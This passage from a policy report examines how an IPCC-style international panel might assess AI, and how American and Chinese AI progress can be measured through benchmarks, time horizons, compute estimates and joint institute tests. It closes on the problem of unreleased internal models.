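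Needing governments' approval makes an assessment more cautious. During the IPCC's fifth assessment, governments fought over a graph that grouped emissions by countries' income and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked, both of which bore on the negotiations for the Paris Agreement. Some of the report's authors complained that the result was a summary *by* policymakers rather than *for* them. The equivalent in an AI assessment would be any sentence comparing American and Chinese progress, which is what a worried government most needs to read.

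Consensus can also exclude unlikely but serious possibilities. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) notes that critics say the IPCC favours expected outcomes that can be quantified, because experts can agree on those, and plays down extreme ones. An AI panel might play down a hidden breakthrough for the same reason, since it is an extreme possibility with very little data to quantify it.

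The IPCC is also struggling to decide when to publish. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the panel's October meeting in Addis Ababa reported that governments had failed for the sixth time in a row to set dates for the next three reports. Some want all three in time for a review of the Paris Agreement that ends in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among those pushing hardest to publish some of them later. By the end of the meeting, delegates had narrowed the choice to four timetables, which Bomzan (2026) sets out in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*. The last report would appear in September 2028 on the fastest timetable and ten months later, in July 2029, on the slowest. Supporters of the slower timetables say the faster ones would rush the authors, whom the IPCC chose only in August 2025.

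Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that on 4 December governments agreed a 2027 budget for the IPCC but postponed talks on the timeline for its seventh assessment report (AR7) until March. The IPCC said in a press release that work could continue. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs its group on physical science, called the release "misleading" because the work would continue under very difficult conditions. An AI panel with the same rules would give any government a chance to delay a forthcoming report it disliked.

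### Three requirements for scientific advice

In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) studied why governments use some scientific advice and ignore the rest, drawing on cases from American water management, international farm research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. They found that advice needs credibility, salience and legitimacy. Advice is credible if its users think it scientifically sound, salient if it bears on a decision they face and reaches them in time, and legitimate if they think the process was fair and took account of their concerns.

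Advice that falls badly short on any one of these tends to fail, even if it does well on the others. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, for example, had little to do with the decisions facing the governments it was written for, and they largely ignored it. The IPCC had trouble with legitimacy in its early years, when developing countries objected that few of their scientists were taking part.

Users can also judge the same report differently. Few officials can check the science themselves, so they judge a report by who took part and which organisation was in charge.

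A follow-up article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), concluded that advice is more likely to work when its producers improve all three qualities together. This is difficult because improving one often weakens another. Letting officials help choose the questions makes the answers more useful to them, but the science may look political. Scientists who keep officials out protect their credibility but risk answering questions that officials do not need answered. Inviting more countries makes the process fairer, but it can fill the report with subjects that some readers do not need.

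Researchers have since applied the same test elsewhere, for instance in *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*. The original cases, such as drought forecasts for farmers, did not involve military rivals, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. Unlike farmers, rivals might suspect that an assessment was meant to make them lower their guard.

### Panels that scientists would run

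The best-known proposal for an IPCC-style AI panel would keep politicians at a distance. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman and Schmidt, 2023), published in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, argued that lawmakers were about to regulate a technology they did not understand. It called for a panel to report which models existed, what they could do and where they might be in three years. Mustafa Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, later helped devise the doctrine of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

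Eight days later they and five others, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a fuller design, the *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). Experts from around the world would assess AI's abilities, its risks and the likely dates of technical milestones, and would develop common benchmarks where none existed. They would have no power to make policy, and would protect companies' intellectual property so that companies would share detailed information.

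This design does well on credibility, and its narrow focus on safety and security would keep it relevant to a government worried about frontier AI. Its weakness is fairness. Governments would have to trust experts without having any part in the work, and the panel would need help from the companies it assessed, one of which Amodei runs. Companies would tell the panel more because it promised confidentiality, but readers such as Chinese officials could not check the conclusions based on that information and would have to trust the experts.

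Bommasani would give the task to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that more than 16,000 people attended in 2024. Bommasani thinks the International AI Safety Report already gathers evidence well, but that nobody has a proper process for turning evidence into scientific agreement. The conference could try one cheaply by setting up a working group that meets through the year, opening a special track for papers that try to settle disputes, and holding debates, with researchers surveyed before and after.

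Bommasani suggests starting with technical questions, such as which tests accurately measure a model's abilities and whether the computing power used in training is a good guide to risk. Even this modest start could benefit rivals, because American and Chinese experts who had already agreed how to measure progress would have less to argue about when a startling result appeared.

NeurIPS would struggle to convince governments that its process was fair to them. Bommasani calls a process legitimate if experts run it and scientists can easily join, whereas Cash and colleagues also ask whether the people who must use the findings accept it. Governments would have no seat, and visa problems already keep some researchers away from the conference. NeurIPS also depends heavily on money from the AI industry. Bommasani thinks it can manage this much as it manages reviewers' conflicts of interest, but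 giving up its sponsors would be harder than excusing a reviewer from one paper.

### Giving governments a say

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, concluded that no single body could be inclusive, fast and rigorous at once. Their paper came out of a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and Oxford's AI governance researchers. It recommends two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years on AI's benefits and risks, with governments closely involved, as at the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a narrower one at least once a year on the most advanced systems, and governments would do little more than endorse the questions. The UN could formally request the annual report as an input to its own, but neither body would have to wait for the other or make its findings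 match the other's.

For most purposes, having both reports is a sensible way to handle the trade-offs, since each can be good at different things. It works less well in a scare, when someone needs a single report that is both up to date and binding. If the scientists reported in March that a rumoured Chinese breakthrough had probably not happened, Washington could reply that it had never approved their text, and the next report requiring its approval might be three years away.

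The scientists' report would also need a host institution. Pouget and colleagues considered the network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test AI systems, as well as the OECD and the International Science Council, which brings together scientific organisations. They insisted that the host at least involve the countries that do most to build advanced AI. This is a problem for the first two, because in 2024 the institutes belonged to a small group of friendly, mostly wealthy countries, and China was unlikely to become an equal partner at the OECD. The Science Council is less politically contentious, but its funding often comes one project at a time.

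Governments did not follow this advice. The UN panel they created in 2025 is led by scientists and reports every year, so there are now two scientist-led assessments and none that governments approve. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientific process at the UN might dilute the content on AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The nearest precedent they described is the UN's committee on atomic radiation, which works in a fairly stable field of science and avoids the economics of nuclear technology. Even there, governments supply data and review drafts.

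During the UN negotiations, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a single body meant to combine speed with political backing in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. A working group of 15 to 20 specialists would cover AI's capabilities and risks, and three others would cover its effects on society, access to the technology, and development. The capabilities group could propose thresholds for judging when an ability becomes dangerous. It would publish a report and update its findings six months later. It could release a preliminary draft as soon as its members reached consensus, without waiting for any government.

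Governments would take part at the final stage, through the council of 40 states, which could amend the annual report. Changing a passage would take 27 votes, so neither the United States nor China could force or block a change alone. Any state could add a footnote of dissent. Removing the veto avoids the IPCC's deadlock, but an outvoted government has little reason to feel that the text is its own. The footnotes might be the most useful part for rivals, because if Beijing disputed a statement about its laboratories, they would show exactly which one.

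The same proposal limits the industry's influence. No more than three members of a working group could have ties to AI companies, and the central committee would exclude anyone currently employed by a company or a government. These rules would reassure governments that distrust Silicon Valley, but they would also exclude some people with inside knowledge.

### Observatories

An observatory is a standing body that collects and publishes data continuously instead of writing periodic reports. In theory, it is the fastest of the designs. The OECD already runs one for AI, but it focuses on countries' policies and trends, so it is not useful for finding a rival's unreleased model.

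Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023), in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, proposed a much more ambitious observatory through the Carnegie Council, which is separate from the Carnegie Endowment. It would keep a register of important AI systems and gather facts on spending, uses and effects. It would also offer governments model laws and publish an annual report with forecasts for the next two or three years. Elsewhere, the Carnegie Council (2023) suggested that an existing neutral organisation could host such a body, since creating a new one would take time.

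The observatory would also keep a worldwide database of AI incidents in a standard format. Mulgan and colleagues hoped that this would reduce miscommunication in what they saw as a likely arms race. Jervis's work on misperception gives some reason to think it might help, because governments tend to mistake a rival's accidents for deliberate plans. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American network, a record of similar accidents elsewhere would make an innocent explanation easier to believe. But the database would help in this way only if countries reported their own accidents honestly.

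The database would not detect a hidden breakthrough, and the register probably wouldn't either. The register would prioritize systems that affect the most people or have the largest social and economic effects, so an unreleased model that a few hundred engineers use inside one company would be unlikely to qualify.

Mulgan and colleagues accept that developers deliberately keep much of the most important work secret, and they suggest encouraging employees to report wrongdoing, as the US government does with generous incentives. This could produce evidence that no company would volunteer, but it might also destroy the trust that the rest of the data depends on. A company would hesitate to share its records with an organisation that was inviting its staff to leak, and the Chinese government might well regard the invitation as espionage.

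### Whether climate is the wrong model

One objection to using the IPCC as a model is that companies and governments hold much of the best evidence about AI, while climate scientists work largely with published evidence. The IPCC does no research of its own, but it can summarise what scientists know because they have published it, and no country can keep the state of the atmosphere secret.

Pouget and colleagues accept this difference and propose trusted intermediaries. A safety institute, for example, could collect test results from several companies, remove the commercially sensitive details and pass the rest to the assessment's writers. Governments could require companies to report, or protect those that did from legal trouble. Suleyman and Schmidt thought that a respected panel would create an expectation of openness even before any law did, and that it could still compile all the public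 information where it lacked full access. These proposals are reasonable for companies, but they do not cover secret military projects, and Beijing would have little reason to trust an intermediary that answered to the British or American government.

The objection is right about the evidence, but it leaves out what the IPCC does best, which is getting governments with opposed interests to accept a text. This is hard even though the IPCC's evidence is public. The dispute over dates has nothing to do with missing data, and opening every AI laboratory would not by itself make the United States and China agree on what the records meant. Secrecy makes the choice of authors matter more for AI than for the climate, because readers who cannot check the evidence have to judge a report by the people who saw it.

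### What the proposals are meant to achieve

Only the observatory proposal mentions reducing confusion between rivals as a goal, in a single sentence about incident reports. The other proposals are mainly meant to help governments regulate AI or cooperate on it.

| Proposal | Governments' part in the text | How often it would report | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman and colleagues, 2023 | None | Regularly | Inform policymakers and the public about AI's abilities and risks |
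| Mulgan and colleagues, 2023 | Close cooperation, with governments among the members | Quick assessments and an annual report | Support regulation, and reduce miscommunication in an arms race |
| Pouget and colleagues, 2024 | Close involvement in the UN report, very little in the scientists' report | Every few years for the UN, yearly for the scientists | Build a common understanding as a basis for joint action |
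| Morse and colleagues, 2025 | Forty states can amend the annual report or add dissents | Every six months, with an annual report | Assess AI's opportunities and risks, and widen access to it |
| Bommasani, 2025 | None | At the yearly conference | Improve AI policy |

Pouget and colleagues do discuss geopolitical tension, but as an obstacle to a good report rather than something the report might ease.

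A panel's purpose affects what it looks for. A regulator wants to know what AI can do and what might go wrong, and it rarely matters which country develops a capability first. A government that fears a hidden breakthrough needs to know how far ahead its rival could be, and whether the panel would have noticed a sudden advance. It may also need an answer within days of a rumour. The special reports that Morse and colleagues propose come closest to providing such an answer. A worried government on the council could ask for a report, but the chair of the working group would decide whether to write it.

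## What can be measured about each country's AI progress

Officials can judge a rival's AI progress from four kinds of public evidence: test scores, the length of tasks that models can finish, estimates of computing power, and trials run by government institutes. None of these covers models that developers keep in-house. For released models, this evidence is much better than the guesswork behind the missile gap, but American and Chinese readers can still take very different numbers from it.

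### Benchmark scores and combined indices

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI models. In April, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests AI for the US Commerce Department, ran nine benchmarks on DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, and CAISI concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI adapted a method from school examinations called item response theory, because a simple average would treat easy and hard questions alike. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the passes and failures, then put the abilities on a scale where each additional 200 points roughly triples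 the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take 28. On a task that V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. The eight-month figure comes from V4 performing about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own tests made V4 look about as good as American models that were only two months old. Much of the difference comes from the choice of benchmarks. On three mathematics contests, V4 scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%, which left little room for a gap. On PortBench, a test of rewriting software in a different programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI built PortBench and has not published it.

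A model can't memorise the answers to unpublished tests, but Beijing can't check the questions either. As precautions, CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to make sure it was running the model properly. A Chinese statistician could still object to the weights. CAISI counts five fields equally, but in the V4 test, cybersecurity and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each. A single puzzle test, on which V4 did badly, could therefore count for as much as three mathematics contests. But V4 did not beat GPT-5.5 on any of the nine benchmarks, so different weights could shrink the gap but not reverse it.

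The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the American research group Epoch AI, combines roughly 40 benchmarks into one scale. According to a chart in the July report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the best score rose by 8.1 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year after that. Assessors can use a trend like this to recognise a surprise. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, more than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted.

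Flaws in benchmarks also carry over into any index built from them. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October. Epoch AI verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

### The gap in late 2026

Estimates from the autumn of 2026 put the best Chinese models two to nine months behind the best American ones. The smallest estimate, two to three months, comes from Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily quoted him in an October article, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

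The same article cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which measured a performance gap of about 3%, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. It also cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the gap at 2.7% in March. Their estimates for the spring therefore differed widely, though both showed an American model ahead.

American estimates are mostly larger. Mantell and Stewart reported in October that the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) was about as good at cybersecurity as the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. Chinese developers are strong in open-weight models. In July, CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, though still behind the American frontier. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models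 may fall behind*, an analysis for the technology site Tom's Hardware, that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

Percentages are the least useful of these figures, because the gap between two good models shrinks towards zero on any test where both score near the maximum. Months are better, but the same lag represents a larger difference in ability when progress is faster. An eight-month lag corresponded to about five points on Epoch's index at the pace before April 2024, and corresponds to about ten at the later pace. China could therefore stay eight months behind while the difference in ability doubled, and each government could truthfully report a different trend. A shared assessment should give both the lag in months and the difference in ability, and name the benchmarks used to measure them.

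### Time horizons

METR, an American research group that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt the same ones. Models usually succeed at the short tasks and fail at the long ones. METR fits a curve to the results to find each model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

METR expresses a model's time horizon in minutes or hours, which a minister can understand more easily than 800 points on CAISI's scale. The estimates are very uncertain for the best models because few of the tasks are long enough to make them fail. In December 2025 METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty.

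A rival could dispute the choice of tasks, because a model that writes software well may do much worse at messier work. The rival could also pick whichever growth rate suits its case. The UN panel's range of four to seven months per doubling covers both the longer trend, in which horizons doubled every 6.6 months, and the period after October 2024, when they doubled every 4.6 months. In a year, horizons become about 3.5 times as long at the first rate and about six times as long at the second.

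### How a figure ages

METR's original study, published on 19 March 2025, found that the best model it tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about 50 minutes. It also found that the length of task models could complete at that success rate had been doubling about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was less than a month old, so the 50-minute figure was almost current.

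Eleven months later, the February 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) gave a figure of about half an hour. This was probably lower than the earlier figure because the report described tasks that AI agents could complete "reliably", a stricter standard than succeeding half the time, though someone who read both documents might have concluded that AI was getting worse. METR also publishes horizons at 80% success, which are several times shorter. By METR's usual standard, the best published figure was already five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, ten times the number in the report. Most of that difference came from the change of standard, and little from delay.

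The UN panel's report of July 2026 shows the effect of delay more clearly. In its text, the panel gave the doubling rate but not a current length, which was wise because a rate goes out of date more slowly. Its data ran to May. If horizons kept doubling every 4.6 months, they had grown by about a third by publication and would be two and a half to three times their May length by early December. A government that waited for the panel's next annual report, due in time for the May 2027 dialogue, could by then be relying on a horizon one-sixth of the true length.

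An assessment could avoid most of this by printing beside every figure the success rate, the date of the newest model tested, and the expected growth since that date.

### Computing power

Test scores measure existing models, while computing power limits what a country can build next. A large data centre is much harder to hide than a new training method.

The UN panel's shares of 75% for the United States and 15% for China cover only the world's 500 largest known AI supercomputers. A secret Chinese cluster would not be among them, so China's true share could be higher. Bogaart and colleagues counted chips and reported a similar split, with 72% of the world's AI computing power going to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

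China also publishes its own total for computing power. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an official conference figure of 788 exaflops in June 2025. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. At face value, the total equals roughly 800,000 H100s, the American chip that analysts use as a unit.

All these figures count chips by location, but a company can use chips in another country. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that cites the *South China Morning Post*, put the computing power that China uses abroad through cloud services at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If that is right, China's developers use more computing power abroad than the official total for all of China in mid-2025, and a count by location credits all of it to other countries. An assessment of what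 Chinese laboratories can train should therefore also count chips by user, although cloud companies' customer records are harder to obtain than satellite pictures.

Outsiders can study a single site quite closely. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, for Epoch AI. They bought satellite images and measured the cooling equipment on and around the buildings. Computer chips turn electricity into heat, so the amount of cooling indicates how much power the chips can use. They excluded one zone of similar buildings because it had few cooling towers and AI servers run very hot. They estimated that the remaining four buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

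Cottier and Bye next looked for signs that the buildings were operating. One image appeared to show water vapour above a cooling tower, and another showed coloured ghosts around the fans, a sign that they were turning. Three of the four buildings seemed to be running. To estimate how many chips the buildings held, they used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed that chips were installed four months after sale. This gave about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of an older type.

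The estimated total for Horinger was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Even the top of the range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity, so it is safe to conclude that Horinger is much smaller.

The same method can track a site over time. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) traces the site's growth from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, and projects 141,000 for early 2028. Earlier buildings there took about two years to go from an empty shell to full operation, so a rival monitoring the site would have plenty of notice.

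Huawei could dispute the result, since it might have installed more cooling than it needs or filled the racks with different chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a wider survey of such sites, in which the group checks its images against permits and company statements. For Horinger, however, it had no independent count of the chips.

The unit is also open to dispute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of an H100, but warns that raw speed is an incomplete measure. One reason, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, is that Chinese chips depend on unstable and poorly documented software. They may therefore do less useful work than H100s with the same total peak speed, and the Horinger figure may make Huawei look stronger than it is.

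Computing power is a poor guide to the gap between American and Chinese models. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Huawei to produce about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia, yet Chinese models are only months behind. Chinese laboratories must be making up the difference, perhaps through foreign chips, better methods or help from American models.

### Joint tests by national institutes

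The quickest official measurement so far came after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A day later, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi had placed above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in one of the rankings on Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, and Axios suggested that this lead might have disappeared.

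Within a week, the British and American governments' testers, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covered only the ability to attack computers. In one trial, each model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. In another, the testers gave the models 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi never did.

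The finding was fast and specific, which made it useful, but it was also narrow. The test did not contradict the Arena ranking, because a model can please Arena's voters and still be poor at hacking. Kimi's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark, and the institutes gave it a wider margin of error than the others. They could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, and a Chinese critic might suspect that this held Kimi back. But Kimi completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, a result the institutes could easily have played down.

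A second institute makes mistakes less likely, but Britain and the United States are close allies, and Beijing would not regard their agreement as independent confirmation. China has proposed a wider group of evaluators. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, launched an International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems in Geneva in July. It invited organisations around the world to share their benchmarks and testing capacity.

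Shared benchmarks would help most with open-weight models. An American and a Chinese institute could download the same copy of Kimi, run the same tasks under the same conditions and compare their scores. If the scores differed, they could look for the cause without either revealing a secret. This would be harder with the best American models, which their developers do not release for download. The United States can therefore test China's strongest public models more thoroughly than China can test America's, and the planned US-China exchange on testing would have to deal with that imbalance.

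### DeepSeek and the surprise of January 2025

DeepSeek's R1 shows that public measurements help little when nobody with power follows them. In November 2024, DeepSeek released a preview of the model and reported mathematics scores close to those of o1-preview, the reasoning model OpenAI had introduced two months earlier. In December it released V3, the model on which it built R1, and stated in a technical report that the final training run had cost about $5.6 million. Specialists noticed these results, but most politicians and investors did not.

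R1 came out on 20 January 2025. A week later the American chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss for any company until then. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call. Investors feared that if a good model could cost so little, the world would need fewer expensive chips. But the $5.6 million figure excluded DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments, as the company stated in its report.

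Part of the shock came from correcting old mistakes about how far behind China was. Zhang told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind since. DW (2026), the German broadcaster, describes a similar change, from as much as five years to a few months. A country is unlikely to make up years in a few weeks, so the old estimates were probably too large. Governments could have learned this before the market reacted if a regular assessment had included DeepSeek's November and December results.

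CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek at the end of September 2025, eight months after R1. It compared three of the company's models, including R1, with four American ones. The best American model did better on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. CAISI also found that an American model of similar ability to DeepSeek's best cost about a third less to use, which undercut the belief that DeepSeek was far cheaper. In April 2026, however, DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. Because the 2025 evaluation compared R1 with models that were many months newer, it could not show how close R1 had been to American models in January.

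Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, presented the 2025 findings as a warning against relying on foreign AI, which gave Chinese readers an easy reason to discount them. CAISI's later evaluations have the same problem. In November 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind the leading American ones, and it reached much the same conclusion about V4 and GLM-5.2 in 2026. These findings may well be accurate, but other governments will want someone else to repeat the tests when a government agency keeps finding its own country ahead.

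### The dispute over distillation

Governments could agree on every model's scores and still disagree about how the developers achieved them. One possible reason is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it gains some of the stronger model's abilities at much lower cost. Soon after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

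By 2026 this had become an official American position. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models", and that American firms were helping to supply the training data.

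Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that the US government considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese experts concede some dependence on foreign ideas. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China needed more breakthroughs of its own and fewer improvements on existing approaches.

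The cause matters because it changes the forecast. If Chinese laboratories mostly learn from American models, they will find it hard to overtake those models, and cutting off their access should slow them down. A hidden Chinese breakthrough would then be fairly unlikely. If their progress comes mainly from their own research, one good idea could eliminate the same eight-month lag. An American government that overestimated the role of distillation might be too relaxed about China and too confident in its own restrictions.

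Benchmarks can offer only hints. V4 did worse on CAISI's private tests than on the ones DeepSeek chose to report. This gap is roughly what one would expect if V4 had copied the answers of its teacher models without gaining all of their ability, but it would also appear if DeepSeek had picked tests that favored V4, or if its training data had included some of the questions.

The American crackdown on distillation may provide a better test, since Chinese progress should slow if the practice was as important as Washington believes. But Ahmed's forecast of a nine-month lag rests on export controls as well as the crackdown, so if Chinese models fall behind, each government can attribute the lag to whichever cause it prefers. More direct evidence would come from American companies' records of who used their models and from Chinese laboratories' training data. The House committee put some of its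 evidence in a classified annex, which Chinese experts cannot examine.

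## Unreleased models and how an assessment could cover them

A government that fears a hidden breakthrough is worried about a model it has been unable to test. Published assessments mostly cover released models, so they are least useful for addressing this fear. In 2026, American developers disclosed enough about their internal work to show roughly what these assessments miss.

### What internal models did before their release

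In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented faster algorithms for two textbook problems. One of them, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method's running time grows with the square of the list's length, and decades of work had produced only slight improvements. Theorists came to assume that no method could lower the exponent below 2, and used this assumption to argue that many other problems were also hard. The new algorithm lowers the exponent to 1.9992, which saves almost no time in practice but proves the assumption false.

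An internal Anthropic model found the algorithm. An employee using it to study open problems in cryptography had asked it to check and improve some proposed constructions. It produced the algorithm instead, in a single session without human input. Anthropic shared the result with Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September under a confidentiality agreement and gave them access to the public version of its model Claude, so even the experts who wrote up the discovery were working with a different system from the one that made it. If Anthropic had kept the result to itself, an outside assessor would have had no reason to suspect that a model could do this.

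For more routine research, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's AI agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks for monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the highest daily use at $23,000. Outsiders could test OpenAI's public models but could not measure any of this themselves.

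OpenAI also gained from having a new model first. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, calling the model Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. Astra helped OpenAI bring some of its plans forward by six months. Liberty also reports that the median researcher was using a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August, which means that use roughly quadrupled by October.

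### How far ahead internal models are

The best public estimate of the gap between internal and public models covers one company, Anthropic, from late February to late September 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) charts the scores of Anthropic's public and internal models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used this chart to calculate the gap for each day. The best internal model was about 5 points ahead on average, or 5.4 after allowing for a period when Anthropic had rolled back its public model Fable.

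Converting points to months requires a rate of progress. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on average, which corresponded to four months. At that rate, a 5-point lead is two and a half months. At the slower pace of 15.3 points a year in the UN panel's chart, it is nearly four. Both conversions are rough, because Anthropic's index may not have quite the same scale as Epoch's. They probably also understate the lead, since METR dated each internal model from the day most employees could use it, and the team that trained it would have had it sooner.

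If public Chinese models are eight months behind American ones, as CAISI estimated, and American companies' internal models are about three months ahead of their public ones, a Chinese laboratory would need a secret model about eleven months ahead of its own public ones to match the American internal models. If the public gap is only two to three months, as Zhang Yaqin estimated, a secret model five or six months ahead would be enough. Eleven months would be extraordinary by Anthropic's standard. Five or six months would be about twice Anthropic's average gap between internal and public models, so a worried American official could not dismiss that possibility as easily.

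The gap between internal and public models may also become permanent. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most capable internal models can be released safely. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), some people would keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others question whether to train new ones at all. If companies kept their new models internal, an assessment based on public models would keep falling further behind, and no later release would correct it.

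Some commentators propose closing the gap between internal and released models instead of measuring it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a law that would make a company wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help build a better one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require the model to be publicly available for at least 90 days first. Brinton similarly wants companies to use only released models in their own research. Patel's and Brinton's rules would let rivals test the systems that drive American progress, but they would also require companies to release models that their own staff consider dangerous, and give Chinese developers more outputs to distil. Even without Patel's condition, a waiting period would help an assessment, because evaluators could test each model before its successor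 existed.

### What leaves a trace

Large projects are hard to hide because they need chips, electricity and buildings. Scher and colleagues list several ways for governments to find the chips: tracking new ones through the supply chain, requiring owners to report them, monitoring power consumption, inspecting suspicious sites and encouraging whistleblowers. Satellite images already show the growth of sites such as Huawei's at Horinger.

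These methods reveal computing capacity but not how a company uses it. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. All of Horinger's estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, running at 40% of their peak speed, would finish such a run in about a day and a half. A satellite might show that the cooling fans were turning that week, but not whether the chips were training a new model, running experiments or answering customers' questions.

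Research done by an existing model leaves even less physical evidence. The session that produced the 3SUM algorithm generated 16 million tokens, or word fragments. Parekh prices a research run of 31 million tokens at about $1,250 at today's top list prices, so the 3SUM session would have cost about $650. Anthropic first needed a capable model, though, and training one takes a large data centre. Physical evidence can therefore narrow down who might have such a model, but it is nearly useless for finding out what they have done with it.

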